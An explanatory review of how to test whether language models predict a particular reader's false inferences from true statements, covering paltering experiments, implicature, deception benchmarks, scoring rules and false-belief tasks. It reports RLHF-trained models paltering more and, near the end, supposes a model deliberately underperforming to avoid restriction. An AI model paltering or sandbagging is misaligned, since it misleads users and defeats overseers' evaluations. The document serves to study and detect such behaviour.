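# Measuring how well language models predict what a specific reader will wrongly infer

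## How a true statement can leave a reader with a false belief

People often form false beliefs after reading only true sentences. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a good deal of what people read. A model may or may not be able to predict what a given reader will wrongly conclude from its text. A writer with that ability can add the missing fact to prevent the misunderstanding, or deliberately choose the true sentence most likely to mislead.

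A wrong inference is a false belief that a reader forms from a true statement. A reader-specific prediction is a forecast of what one described person or narrow audience, rather than the average reader, will believe after reading a text.

### A trial with no serious side effects

Suppose the seller of a new medicine truthfully says "nobody in our trial had a serious side effect", but the trial had only 20 people and the medicine causes a serious side effect in 5% of those who take it. In a trial of that size, there is about a 36% chance that nobody has a serious side effect.

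Two buyers, Ruth and Omar, read the sentence. Beforehand, each thinks the rate of serious side effects is either 1% or 5%, and gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. Credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 1. Ruth knows that 20 people took part in the trial. Omar thinks medical trials are large, so he assumes 200 did.

Bayes' rule gives the credence that each of them should have afterwards. It weights each possibility by how probable that possibility made the thing the reader has just learned. If the rate is r, and patients react independently of one another, the chance that none of n patients has a serious side effect is (1 − r)^n. Ruth and Omar both start at 0.5, so the starting credences cancel, and their new credence in the 1% rate is

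0.99^n / (0.99^n + 0.95^n)

| Reader | Trial size the reader has in mind | Chance of a clean trial if the rate is 1% | Chance of a clean trial if the rate is 5% | Credence in the (false) 1% rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20 | 0.818 | 0.358 | about 0.70 |
| Omar | 200 | 0.134 | 0.00004 | above 0.999 |

For Ruth, the clean trial favours the 1% rate by odds of about 2.3 to 1. For Omar, the odds are about 3,800 to 1, because ten times as many patients raises the odds to the tenth power.

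Both now lean towards a false claim, though neither has reasoned badly. Ruth's 0.70 is the right response to her evidence, which happened to point the wrong way. Omar already assumed a trial size of 200, and the seller's sentence didn't correct that. If the seller told him the actual size, his probability would fall only to Ruth's 0.70.

Whether a true statement misleads a reader also depends on her starting credence. A nurse who has seen similar medicines go wrong might start with a credence of only 0.1 in the 1% rate. If she knows that the trial had 20 people, she ends at about 0.20. She still thinks 5%, the true rate, is far more likely, so the seller's sentence has shifted her belief without seriously misleading her.

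A forecaster who considered only the average of Ruth's and Omar's credences would predict 0.85 for both and be off by about 0.15 for each. Any score meant to measure reader-specific prediction has to reflect those errors.

### Implicature, lying and misleading

The seller's sentence literally means only that nobody in the trial had a serious side effect, which could be true even if the trial had two patients. Omar infers more because he assumes the seller is trying to be helpful. In lectures he gave in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice used the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without saying it, because listeners assume that the speaker is being cooperative and relevant. He sorted listeners' expectations into four categories: quantity (give as much information as the purpose needs), quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be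 clear).

Omar reasons roughly as follows. He wants to know whether the medicine is safe, and the seller has offered the trial as an answer. A trial too small to reveal a 5% rate would be a poor answer, so a cooperative seller would have said it was small or not mentioned the trial at all. The trial must therefore have been large enough to be useful evidence.

A speaker can take back an implicature without contradicting herself, which distinguishes it from the literal meaning. The seller could add "but there were only twenty of them" to take back the suggestion of a large trial. If she added "but three of them did", she would contradict herself.

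Grice's account explains the direction of Omar's error better than its size. The implicature is only that the trial was large enough to be worth citing. The figure of 200 comes from Omar's beliefs about medical research, and a buyer with different beliefs might have assumed 50 or 2,000. Predicting what a specific reader will infer therefore takes much more than a theory of what a reasonable listener may infer.

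Lying is usually defined as asserting something one believes to be false. The seller did not do that, even if she hoped Omar would draw the conclusion he did. Another philosopher, Jennifer Saul, examined the difference between lying and misleading in her 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*. In one of her cases, a dying woman asks how her son is. The speaker saw him in good health the day before but knows that he has since died in an accident. Replying that he was fine yesterday would mislead the woman without lying to her. Saul doubted that misleading is in general morally better than lying, and in this case it is hard to see why the careful wording would be better than a kind lie. Although Saul's question was about morality, psychologists have tested how lies and misleading truths affect what people believe, and the choice between them may make very little difference to the false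 belief that results.

### Experiments on paltering

In January 1998 an interviewer asked President Bill Clinton about a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky, and Clinton answered "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months before, so the present tense was accurate, but many viewers inferred that there had never been one. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses the exchange to introduce paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It distinguishes paltering from lying by commission, in which the speaker states something false, and from lying by omission, in which the speaker keeps quiet and lets a mistaken belief stand. Omission requires the victim to already hold the mistaken belief or fail to ask, whereas a palterer can influence the victim's beliefs directly.

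The experiment most relevant to wrong inferences was a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students each played a landowner negotiating with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The owners knew that the buyer's firm built housing, but not that the buyer planned a commercial development this time. The researchers prompted them to ask about the buyer's plans. Depending on the group, the buyer told the truth, claimed to be planning housing, or paltered, beginning with "We have only ever developed residential property before." The owners then wrote down the lowest price they would accept and what they thought the buyer intended. Finally, they learned the real plan and rated the buyer's honesty.

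| Buyer's reply | Owners who believed the plan was commercial (the truth) | Average lowest acceptable price | Honesty rating after disclosure (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter, a true sentence about the firm's past, had nearly as much effect as the lie, a false sentence about its plans. The two did not differ reliably on any of these measures.

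Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the 8% figure. First, the owners already assumed the buyer was a housing developer, so the palter only had to confirm what they expected. Second, the figure counts the owners who held the true belief. The other 92% may not all have shared one false belief, because the questionnaire also offered luxury condominiums and "no idea" as answers.

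A later experiment in the same paper measured the specific false belief. Rogers and colleagues analysed 98 pairs of online participants who negotiated over similar land by text chat. Among sellers whose buyer had been told to palter, 83% came away believing that the buyer planned housing, compared with 38% of those whose buyer had been told to answer honestly. The 38% is high partly because only about half of the buyers told to answer honestly did so, and a fifth paltered without being told to. The 17% of sellers in the paltering group who did not form this belief are the most relevant to reader-specific prediction. Some of them may never have received a palter, since only 81% of the buyers in that group delivered one. The others presumably read a misleading sentence and did not draw the usual conclusion from it. The researchers did not ask the buyers to predict which sellers those would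 be.

People also seem readier to palter than to lie. In another experiment, 550 online participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year, to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Some chose between telling the truth and flatly denying any problems. The rest chose between telling the truth and paltering, by saying that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble last week in the cold. A larger share chose the palter (71%) than the denial (55%), even though the denial had an 80% chance of making the sale and the palter only 60%. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% reported paltering in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% reported lying by commission.

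Palterers judge themselves less harshly than their targets do. In the chat negotiation, buyers instructed to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8. Rogers and colleagues interpret this gap as a failure to anticipate how the target will react. The gap is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the buyers rated their own honesty and did not predict the sellers' rating. Still, a person might be good at predicting which false belief a sentence will produce but poor at predicting the target's anger on learning the truth.

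One of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, later faced allegations, which she denies, of data fabrication in other papers. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors report that she helped collect data only for the survey of executives, and the fourth, Richard Zeckhauser, says he does not know. The measurements of belief from the two negotiations therefore appear to have been collected without her.

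### Fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion in language models

Researchers who study deception by language models divide it in much the same way, by mechanism. Fabrication is producing false content, omission is leaving out relevant truths, and pragmatic distortion is misleading with true statements through framing, emphasis or implicature. Paltering is roughly deliberate pragmatic distortion. These categories overlap. The seller's sentence omits the size of the trial, but the omission misleads Omar only because he draws an implicature from the words that remain.

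Tests of deception in language models have focused on fabrication. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* surveys 35 benchmarks in one version, all of which test false statements and none of which targets pragmatic distortion. A fuller version from 2026 covers 50 benchmarks. It reports that all 50 test fabrication, although its appendix lists one, AbstentionBench, under omission alone. It also reports that 18% test omission and that three touch on pragmatic distortion without making it their main subject. Those three are ELEPHANT, which tests flattery and excessive agreement, WOLF, which uses a game of hidden roles, and PersuSafety, which tests unethical persuasion.

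The imbalance arises because a grader needs to know more to catch pragmatic distortion than to catch fabrication. To catch a fabrication, the grader compares an answer with a reference fact. According to the survey, a test of pragmatic distortion must assess what users would infer rather than whether the words are literally true. When users differ as Ruth and Omar do, the grader also needs to know which user is reading.

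The count of 50 was incomplete, and newer work has begun to fill the gap. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) is a benchmark for pragmatic distortion. Each of its 160 scenarios gives a model six facts that the scenario stipulates as true, three favourable to some decision and three unfavourable. The model writes one summary under neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution with an objective, such as a university that wants more students. Across 12 model configurations, the objective changed the order and wording of the facts but hardly changed which ones the models included. A second model rated the wording of each fact on a scale from −1 (unfavourable to the objective) through 0 to 1 (favourable). The average shift between the neutral and institutional summaries ranged from 0.15 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.30 for DeepSeek v4 in its reasoning mode. Wording such as "just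 $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900 moves the score. *JANUS* measures the text but not how a reordered summary affects readers' beliefs.

Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, likewise grade texts. Their system splits the background information into single facts and gives each a weight w from 1 to 3, the top weight going to facts on which the central conclusion depends. It then scores how far the response manipulates each fact, from 0 to 1, under quantity, quality, relation and manner. Those are Grice's four headings, though Cai and colleagues take them from Information Manipulation Theory, an account of deception from communication studies. If m is the mean of a fact's four scores, the index for the whole response is

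sum of (w × m) / sum of w

Suppose two facts are relevant to the seller's sentence, each with the top weight of 3: nobody had a serious side effect, and the trial had 20 people. The seller reports the first fact faithfully, so its m is 0. She leaves out the second, which scores 1 for quantity and 0 under the other headings, so its m is 0.25. The index is (3 × 0 + 3 × 0.25) / 6, or 0.125. Because the index has no term for the reader, it is the same for Ruth and Omar, although one ends at 0.70 and the other above 0.999. An index of this kind can still flag a text for a human to check.

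Evidence about actual readers is scarcer, but Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, recorded what people did after talking to an AI shopping assistant. They compared small, older Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that adjusts a model towards answers people rate highly. In a simulated marketplace, the training raised the frequency of paltering by 57.8%. They also used a regression to estimate how four kinds of misleading language related to the quality of buyers' decisions. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 on their utility measure before the training and 0.89 afterwards, when its loss was larger than that of any other kind, including unverified claims.

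Liang and colleagues used a language model to label the paltering, and the people who checked its labels agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.03 and 0.18. Agreement could be this low because the categories were vague or because the sentences mislead some people and not others, and we can't tell which from these figures.

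Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages in readers and the one the evidence and context warrant, whether or not the individual statements are true. One example is a social media post with accurate figures for a US poverty measure under two presidents. The post encourages readers to credit one president and blame the other, and gives too little weight to the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes in the same years. This definition is close to the idea of a wrong inference, but Yi assigns each message a single likely interpretation. That may be a fair simplification for a widely shared political post, but for the seller's sentence it would hide the difference between Ruth and Omar.

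### Predicting, causing and intending a wrong inference

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from these. In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tied it to deception, arguing that one sub-goal of a deceiver's plan is for the other person to hold a false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) takes up this argument.

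That argument concerns someone who means to deceive, and it is easily misapplied to cases where nobody does. Someone predicts Omar's wrong inference by saying beforehand that he will become nearly certain that the rate is 1%. Whoever gives him the sentence causes the inference. The seller intends it only if she picks the sentence because it will produce that belief.

A person can cause, predict or intend a reader's false belief without doing all three. A shop assistant who repeats the trial result from a brochure, without knowing how many people took part, causes Omar's error but neither predicts nor intends it. A regulator who reads the same brochure may predict the error exactly and prevent it by requiring the words "in a trial of 20 people". A salesman bound to a script may foresee that some buyers will misread it and have no wish either way. A seller who hopes to make Ruth certain of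 the 1% rate intends a belief that Ruth will not form, because the seller has misjudged what Ruth knows.

The experiments on people and the tests on models are mostly evidence about whether a speaker causes false beliefs, not whether the speaker predicts them. In the face-to-face negotiation, the researchers wrote the misleading lines and trained the buyers to deliver them, so the owners' false beliefs tell us little about how well the buyers could predict. The rise in paltering that Liang and colleagues found can also be explained without prediction. If people gave higher ratings to answers that happened to mislead them pleasantly, training would make such answers more common, even in a model with no representation of what any particular buyer would come to believe. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* makes a corresponding distinction between misleading outputs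 that are artefacts of training and outputs that a model selects as a means to an end. Only the second kind could be strategic deception, which is misleading someone because their false belief serves an objective the system is pursuing.

How often a model misleads people doesn't show how well it can predict what a specific reader will wrongly infer. It may mislead people often without being able to make such predictions, or it may predict well and use that skill only to prevent false beliefs, for example by mentioning the size of a trial. To measure this skill, researchers need the model's forecast of what a particular reader will infer, made before that reader sees the text, and a record of what the reader then believed.

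## Defining and scoring a prediction of a reader's wrong inference

To test this skill, a tester gives the model a true statement s, a description of a reader r and a false claim q. The model forecasts the credence r will have in q after r reads s. The reader then reads s and reports a credence in q, and the tester compares the two numbers. In the side-effect example, s is the seller's sentence and q is the claim that the rate of serious side effects is 1%. A perfect forecaster would predict 0.70 for Ruth and 1.00 (rounded) for Omar.

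A credence reported after reading reflects both s and what the reader already believed. A buyer who was already certain of the 1% rate would also report 1.00, even though the seller's sentence had no effect. The tester can separate the two by measuring credence before reading as well and scoring forecasts of the belief shift, the difference between a person's ratings before and after a message. Alternatively, a control group of similar readers can rate q without seeing s.

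The task's difficulty depends on the description of the reader. If it includes Omar's belief that 200 people took part, the forecaster needs only Bayes' rule. If it gives only his background, as an accountant who followed the news about large vaccine trials, the forecaster must first estimate what trial size he will assume.

In an open-ended version of the test, the model sees only s and the description, and has to name q itself. For example, Omar might wrongly conclude that the trial was large, that a regulator has approved the medicine, or that mild side effects are rare too. This version suits an editor who wants to prevent misunderstandings and has to find q first, while the closed version is enough for someone who wants to mislead Omar and already has a q in mind. Open-ended answers are harder to score, because readers must write their conclusions in their own words and a judge must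 decide which ones match the model's. A model could also get a match by listing fifty claims, so the tester should cap the number and ask for a probability for each.

### Five requirements of a direct test

1. The statement is true. If it were false, a forecaster could do well just by guessing how far the reader trusts the speaker.
2. The claim that the reader infers is false. Otherwise the test measures how well the model predicts correct understanding. The tester has to know the real side-effect rate, or stipulate one for an invented medicine.
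3. The tester measures the reader's resulting belief and does not assume it. A grader's opinion that a text is misleading is no substitute, and neither is an index computed from the text alone, such as the one in *DECOR*.
4. Readers differ, so that one forecast cannot fit all of them, and their descriptions give some clue to the difference. If every buyer ended near 0.85, a forecaster could say 0.85 each time without knowing anything about any of them.
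5. The tester compares the model's score with simple baselines, meaning forecasts that anyone could make with little or no insight into the reader.

### Squared error and the baselines

If f is the forecast for a reader and c is the credence the reader reports, the squared error is (f − c)². The score is the mean squared error over all readers, and lower is better.

| Forecaster | Forecast for Ruth (reports 0.70) | Forecast for Omar (reports 1.00) | Mean squared error |
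|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both readers the average | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.0225 |
| Distinguishes the readers | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Distinguishes them the wrong way round | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| Assumes that nobody's belief moves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1450 |
| Projects its own correct belief | 0 | 0 | 0.7450 |

The reader-specific gain is the share of the averaging forecaster's error that a model removes:

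gain = 1 − (model's error / error of the same forecast for everyone)

For the forecasts of 0.75 and 0.95, this is 1 − 0.0025/0.0225, or 89%. Swapping the two forecasts leaves their average unchanged, but the gain falls to −178%, so the forecaster would have done better to predict the average of 0.85 for each reader. In a real test, nobody knows that average beforehand, so the tester estimates it from other people who read the same statement, leaving out the reader whose belief is being predicted.

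This averaging baseline is hard to beat. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, examined survey research in which language models predict specific people's answers from descriptions of them. In all four datasets, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 100-point scales. Of the 52 applied studies they reviewed, only six had compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none reported this baseline. Most of the predictions came from GPT-4.1 or weaker models, and models have improved since. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro distinguished people no better than GPT-4.1 in the one dataset on which they were tested.

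The predictions contained some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, the squared correlation between predicted and actual departures from the average fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. The model's predictions could therefore distinguish people slightly and still be less accurate than a forecast that made no attempt to distinguish them.

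Part of the explanation is in a much older analysis of how people judge one another. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed that a judge who distinguishes between people on poor evidence adds error, even when the distinctions are better than chance. Let σ be the standard deviation of the readers' credences, σ_f that of the forecasts, and ρ the correlation between the two. If the forecasts are right on average, then

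mean squared error = σ² + σ_f² − 2ρσσ_f

Predicting the average credence for every reader gives a mean squared error of σ², the variance of the credences. If the forecasts have a correlation ρ of 0.4 with the credences and vary as much as they do, the error is 1.2σ², which is 20% worse. The best spread under Cronbach's rule is ρσ, and shrinking the forecasts to that spread cuts the error to 0.84σ², which is 16% better than predicting the average. GPT-4.1's squared correlation of 4.44% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.21, but its predictions typically varied 0.63 times as much as people's answers, about three times the best spread. To find out whether a model's forecasts fail to track differences between readers or only exaggerate them, a tester can estimate a shrinkage factor on one set of readers, apply it to another set, and report the scores with and without shrinkage.

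The forecast of 0 for both readers comes from a model that knows the true rate is 5% and projects that knowledge onto them. Projection can look like insight when the reader is well informed. A regulator who also knew the rate would report a credence of 0, and the model's forecast would be exactly right. A test in which most readers avoid the mistake will therefore overstate the model's ability to predict wrong inferences.

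There is some reason to expect projection from language models. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that as models have become better at predicting the next word, their predictions have become worse at explaining how long people take to read each word. They attribute this to the models' greater knowledge and better memory. For example, a large model will expect the word "Tupelo" where a reader who doesn't know Elvis Presley's birthplace will not. However, reading times are very different from explicit forecasts of belief, and a model that knows more than Omar might still accurately represent what he doesn't know.

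### Proper scoring rules, calibration and correlation

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they actually believe. Suppose the tester asks only whether Omar's credence in q will exceed 0.5, and the model's actual estimate of the probability is 0.7. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, and reporting 1 gives 0.30. The absolute difference |p − y| is not a proper score, because reporting 0.7 would give an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting 1 only 0.30. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) also describes the logarithmic score, which is −log of the probability given to the actual outcome. It is proper too, but it gives a very large penalty when that probability is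 close to zero.

When the target is a credence rather than a yes-or-no event, the tester must also specify what a single predicted number represents, such as the mean or the median of the forecaster's distribution. If a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a reader is like Omar and will report 1.00, and a 40% chance that she is like Ruth and will report 0.70, the mean is 0.88 and the median is 1.00. The forecaster would minimise expected squared error by stating the mean and expected absolute error by stating the median.

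*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a score poorly matched to the quantity being forecast can rank an uninformed forecaster above an informed one. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and stated the true mean each day, while another stated 0.05 every day. The second had the lower absolute error, 0.96 versus 0.97. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either how they will be scored or which quantity to state. Here, the tester would tell the model that it will be scored by squared error. A tester can also ask for the whole distribution and use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

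Correlation alone is a poor score. A model that forecast 0.10 for Ruth and 0.40 for Omar would get their order and the gap between them right, so its forecasts would correlate perfectly with their credences, but each would be wrong by 0.60. Calibration alone is also inadequate. A model is calibrated if its forecasts match the average outcome among the readers who receive them. The forecast of 0.85 for everyone is perfectly calibrated because those readers average 0.85, but it doesn't distinguish Ruth from Omar.

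Waghmare and Ziegel describe a standard way to divide an average score into miscalibration, discrimination (how well the forecasts separate different outcomes) and uncertainty (how much the outcomes vary to begin with). For squared error,

mean squared error = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

For Ruth and Omar, the uncertainty is 0.0225. Forecasting 0.85 for both gives no miscalibration and no discrimination, so the error is 0.0225. Forecasting 0.10 and 0.40 gives the maximum discrimination of 0.0225 but a miscalibration of 0.36, so the error is 0.36. Reporting the parts separately would show whether a model fails to distinguish between readers, or distinguishes between them but its forecasts are too high or too low.

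A correlation computed across many statements is also misleading. Some statements mislead nearly everybody and others hardly anyone, so a model that predicted each statement's average for every reader would get a high correlation without using any information about the readers. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, GPT-4.1's average prediction for each question correlated at 0.77 with the average human answer, but the same predictions captured only 4.44% of the variation between people. Subtracting each statement's average before computing the correlation corrects for this.

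### Readers who change their answers

If Ruth were equally likely to report 0.60 or 0.80 on any given day, the best forecast would be 0.70, and its expected squared error would be 0.01, which no amount of knowledge about Ruth could reduce.

In one dataset that Ahn and colleagues used, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Only 61.2% of the variance in how individuals departed from the average answer was stable, so a forecaster who knew everything stable about these people could explain at most that much. The language model explained 5.28% of the variance, about 9% of that ceiling, so the participants' inconsistency accounts for only part of its failure.

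Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers. Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents built from two-hour interviews were 85% as accurate as the participants were when reproducing their own answers two weeks later. A high ratio does not by itself show that a model predicts individuals, so the averaging baseline is still needed. In the four-week dataset, Ahn and colleagues found that the model reached 89.0% of people's own accuracy and the baseline reached 92.6%.

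Retesting a wrong inference is harder than retesting an opinion. After four weeks Ruth may have forgotten the seller's sentence or looked up the medicine, and after ten minutes she will remember her first answer. A possible compromise is to show her matching sentences about two invented medicines and measure how much her answers differ.

### Questions that suggest the inference

A reader who never thought about q may start to believe it when a questionnaire mentions it. In *Embedded implicatures?!?*, Geurts and Pouscoulous (2009) asked 29 Dutch students whether "Some of the B's are in the box on the left" implies that not all the B's are there, and 62% said yes. They also showed the same students a picture in which all the B's were in the left-hand box and asked whether the sentence described it correctly. Only 34% said no, the answer that someone who had drawn the inference should give.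 Asking about q may therefore lead researchers to overestimate how many people drew the inference unprompted.

The picture task may instead underestimate how often readers draw an inference. *Embedded implicatures observed* reports that in a more sensitive version, with several pictures to choose from, participants preferred the stronger "some but not all" reading in complex sentences where Geurts and Pouscoulous had found no such preference. For the side-effect example, a tester could ask Omar for his best estimate of the rate before naming any figure, or ask how much he would pay for the medicine. It would also help to hide q among unrelated questions. A control group that answers the same questions without reading the seller's sentence would show how much of the belief comes from the questions alone.

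### Simulated readers

Recruiting readers is expensive, so testers may want to have a language model simulate Ruth and Omar. If the same model also makes the forecasts, a good score may show only that its forecasts match its own simulations. For example, it could predict that Omar will notice how small the trial was, and then simulate him noticing it, when the real Omar does not.

Research on models as survey respondents supports this worry. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told models to play people who had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. The personas never claimed to know them when asked directly, in 96 questions to each of two models. In a separate experiment, five models rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium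 husk. The invented names were imperfect matches, so part of the gap may come from how the names look. Even so, asking a simulated reader whether it knows something is not enough to check that its answers don't draw on that knowledge.

In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) had 30 undergraduates answer questions before and after reading about research findings. A model told only to answer as a reader was too accurate and never chose "I do not know". Adding a persona hardly helped. The model came much closer to the students' answers when it worked from a short memory of the text and gave probabilities for all the options, including "I do not know", but it still overestimated what the students knew before reading. A simulated Omar with the same defect would be too hard to mislead.

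Using another company's model to play the readers only partly solves the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker average correlation of 0.21 among ten models acting as judges, but even that makes the ten judges equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)).

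The choice of simulated reader can reverse a result. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, compared five frontier models with a naive persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. The naive persuader came first or second of the six when ordinary prompted models played the audience, but last when the audience was a simulation with explicit, linked beliefs. Moore and colleagues argue that their simulation is more like a person, but much of their evidence comes from another language model's judgments. The simulations had nearly the same error when measured against real participants' beliefs.

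A tester could still use simulated readers to find candidate false claims, then measure belief in real readers. Simulated readers can reproduce many typical human misconceptions, although usually less often than people do, according to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026). Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss statistical calibration, which corrects a large set of simulated answers with a smaller set of human ones. They warn that low average error doesn't justify skipping this correction, because even small errors can distort a comparison if they correlate with the variable under study. For example, if simulated readers were too knowledgeable only when playing people like Omar, they would shrink the difference that the test is meant to measure.

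### Leaked items, deliberate failure and debriefing

A model may have seen the test material in training. Ahn and colleagues checked a model fine-tuned on 170 social science studies. It explained 7.57% of the variation between people in those studies but only 0.73% in 40 studies kept out of its training, where an untuned model explained 1.77%. If a test reused the negotiation over land from the paltering experiments, a model could score well by reproducing the published results. A test can avoid this by using new statements about invented products and collecting readers' beliefs after the model's training ended. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, in which only one study used scenarios that were new to the model.

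A model might also underperform on purpose, for instance if it could tell that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. If it answered 0.85 for both Ruth and Omar, it would look just like a model that cannot distinguish them. The tester could then ask it to write a helpful note for each buyer. If it told Omar that the trial had only 20 people but left this out for Ruth, who already knows, it would have used a difference between them that its forecasts did not reflect. Consistently reversed forecasts across many readers would also be suspicious, because a model has to tell readers apart to reverse its forecasts reliably. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence about the skill than high scores, which are hard to get by accident on new items.

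Finally, a test with real readers leaves some of them with false beliefs, which the tester has to correct. Moore and colleagues told their participants after the experiment that they had been talking to a language model. In a test of wrong inferences, the tester would also have to correct q, by telling Omar how many people took part and what the real rate was. Measuring how consistent readers are requires questioning them again before the correction, so a four-week gap would leave Omar misled for a month. The delay would do him little harm if the medicine were invented, so that he couldn't buy it, and the second question came later in the same session.

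## What false-belief tasks test

Much of the evidence that language models can track what people believe comes from false-belief tasks, in which the test-taker must say what someone with a false belief thinks or will do. Psychologists designed these tasks for young children. Passing one requires predicting a false belief, so they are an obvious place to look for the ability to predict wrong inferences. However, the characters in them usually hold a false belief because they did not see something, whereas Omar's came from a sentence he read and understood.

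### Maxi, Sally and Anne

In the story that Wimmer and Perner used in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The child listening to the story has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the first cupboard. A child who names the second one assumes that Maxi knows what she knows, like a forecaster who expects Omar to know the true side-effect rate.

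In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues acted out a simpler version with two dolls:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
2. Anne takes the marble out and puts it in her box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for the marble.

The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the start, to check that the child followed the story. Children begin to pass such tests at around age four, according to Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

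A child could give the right answer just by always naming the first hiding place. That strategy fails in the true-belief control, because Sally watches Anne move the marble and the right answer is the box.

Second-order tasks test reasoning about what one person thinks another person believes. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 46 theory-of-mind tasks for language models, gives an example about a handbag labelled "cabbage". Xiaogang opens it, finds a hat and closes it again. Xiaoming then comes in and sees the bag. He expects it to contain cabbage, which is a first-order false belief. He also thinks Xiaogang expects cabbage, and this second-order belief is false too, because Xiaogang has seen the hat.

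Wrong inferences can involve second-order beliefs. To predict that Omar will assume there was a large trial, a forecaster may have to work out what he thinks the seller believes about the trial.

### Early results with language models

According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 got 93% of his false-belief tasks right, about the level of a nine-year-old. For the version he published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4, a newer model, solved about as many as a six-year-old. The later test was stricter because models also had to get matching true-belief versions right, so the lower age does not mean that models had got worse.

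The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the stories could make language models fail false-belief tasks. In one classic task, a person finds a bag full of popcorn with the label "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but failed to recognise that the person's belief was different in the altered ones.

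Kosinski argued that either models that pass false-belief tasks have theory of mind, or psychologists must reconsider decades of research that relied on the tasks. Ullman replied that one can accept the tasks as tests of children and still doubt that a model that passes them has theory of mind. This seems right, because a language model, unlike a four-year-old, may have read hundreds of written versions of the Sally and Anne story.

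Also in 2023, Sean Trott and colleagues compared GPT-3 with 613 people, each of whom completed one new story. People gave the right answer about 83% of the time and GPT-3 about 75%.

### Open-weight models and the word "thinks"

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same stories to 41 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible next words:

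log odds = log p(garage) − log p(fridge)

A positive value is correct if David was out when Marta moved the wine, and a negative value is correct if he saw her move it. Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differed in whether the character saw the move, the order in which the passage mentioned the two places, and whether the last sentence used "thinks" or "looks for".

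Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) responded reliably to what the character had seen. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best model scored 74.5%. Accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in model size. The models were older and mostly small, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and had to produce the next word without any reasoning. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about frontier models in late 2026.

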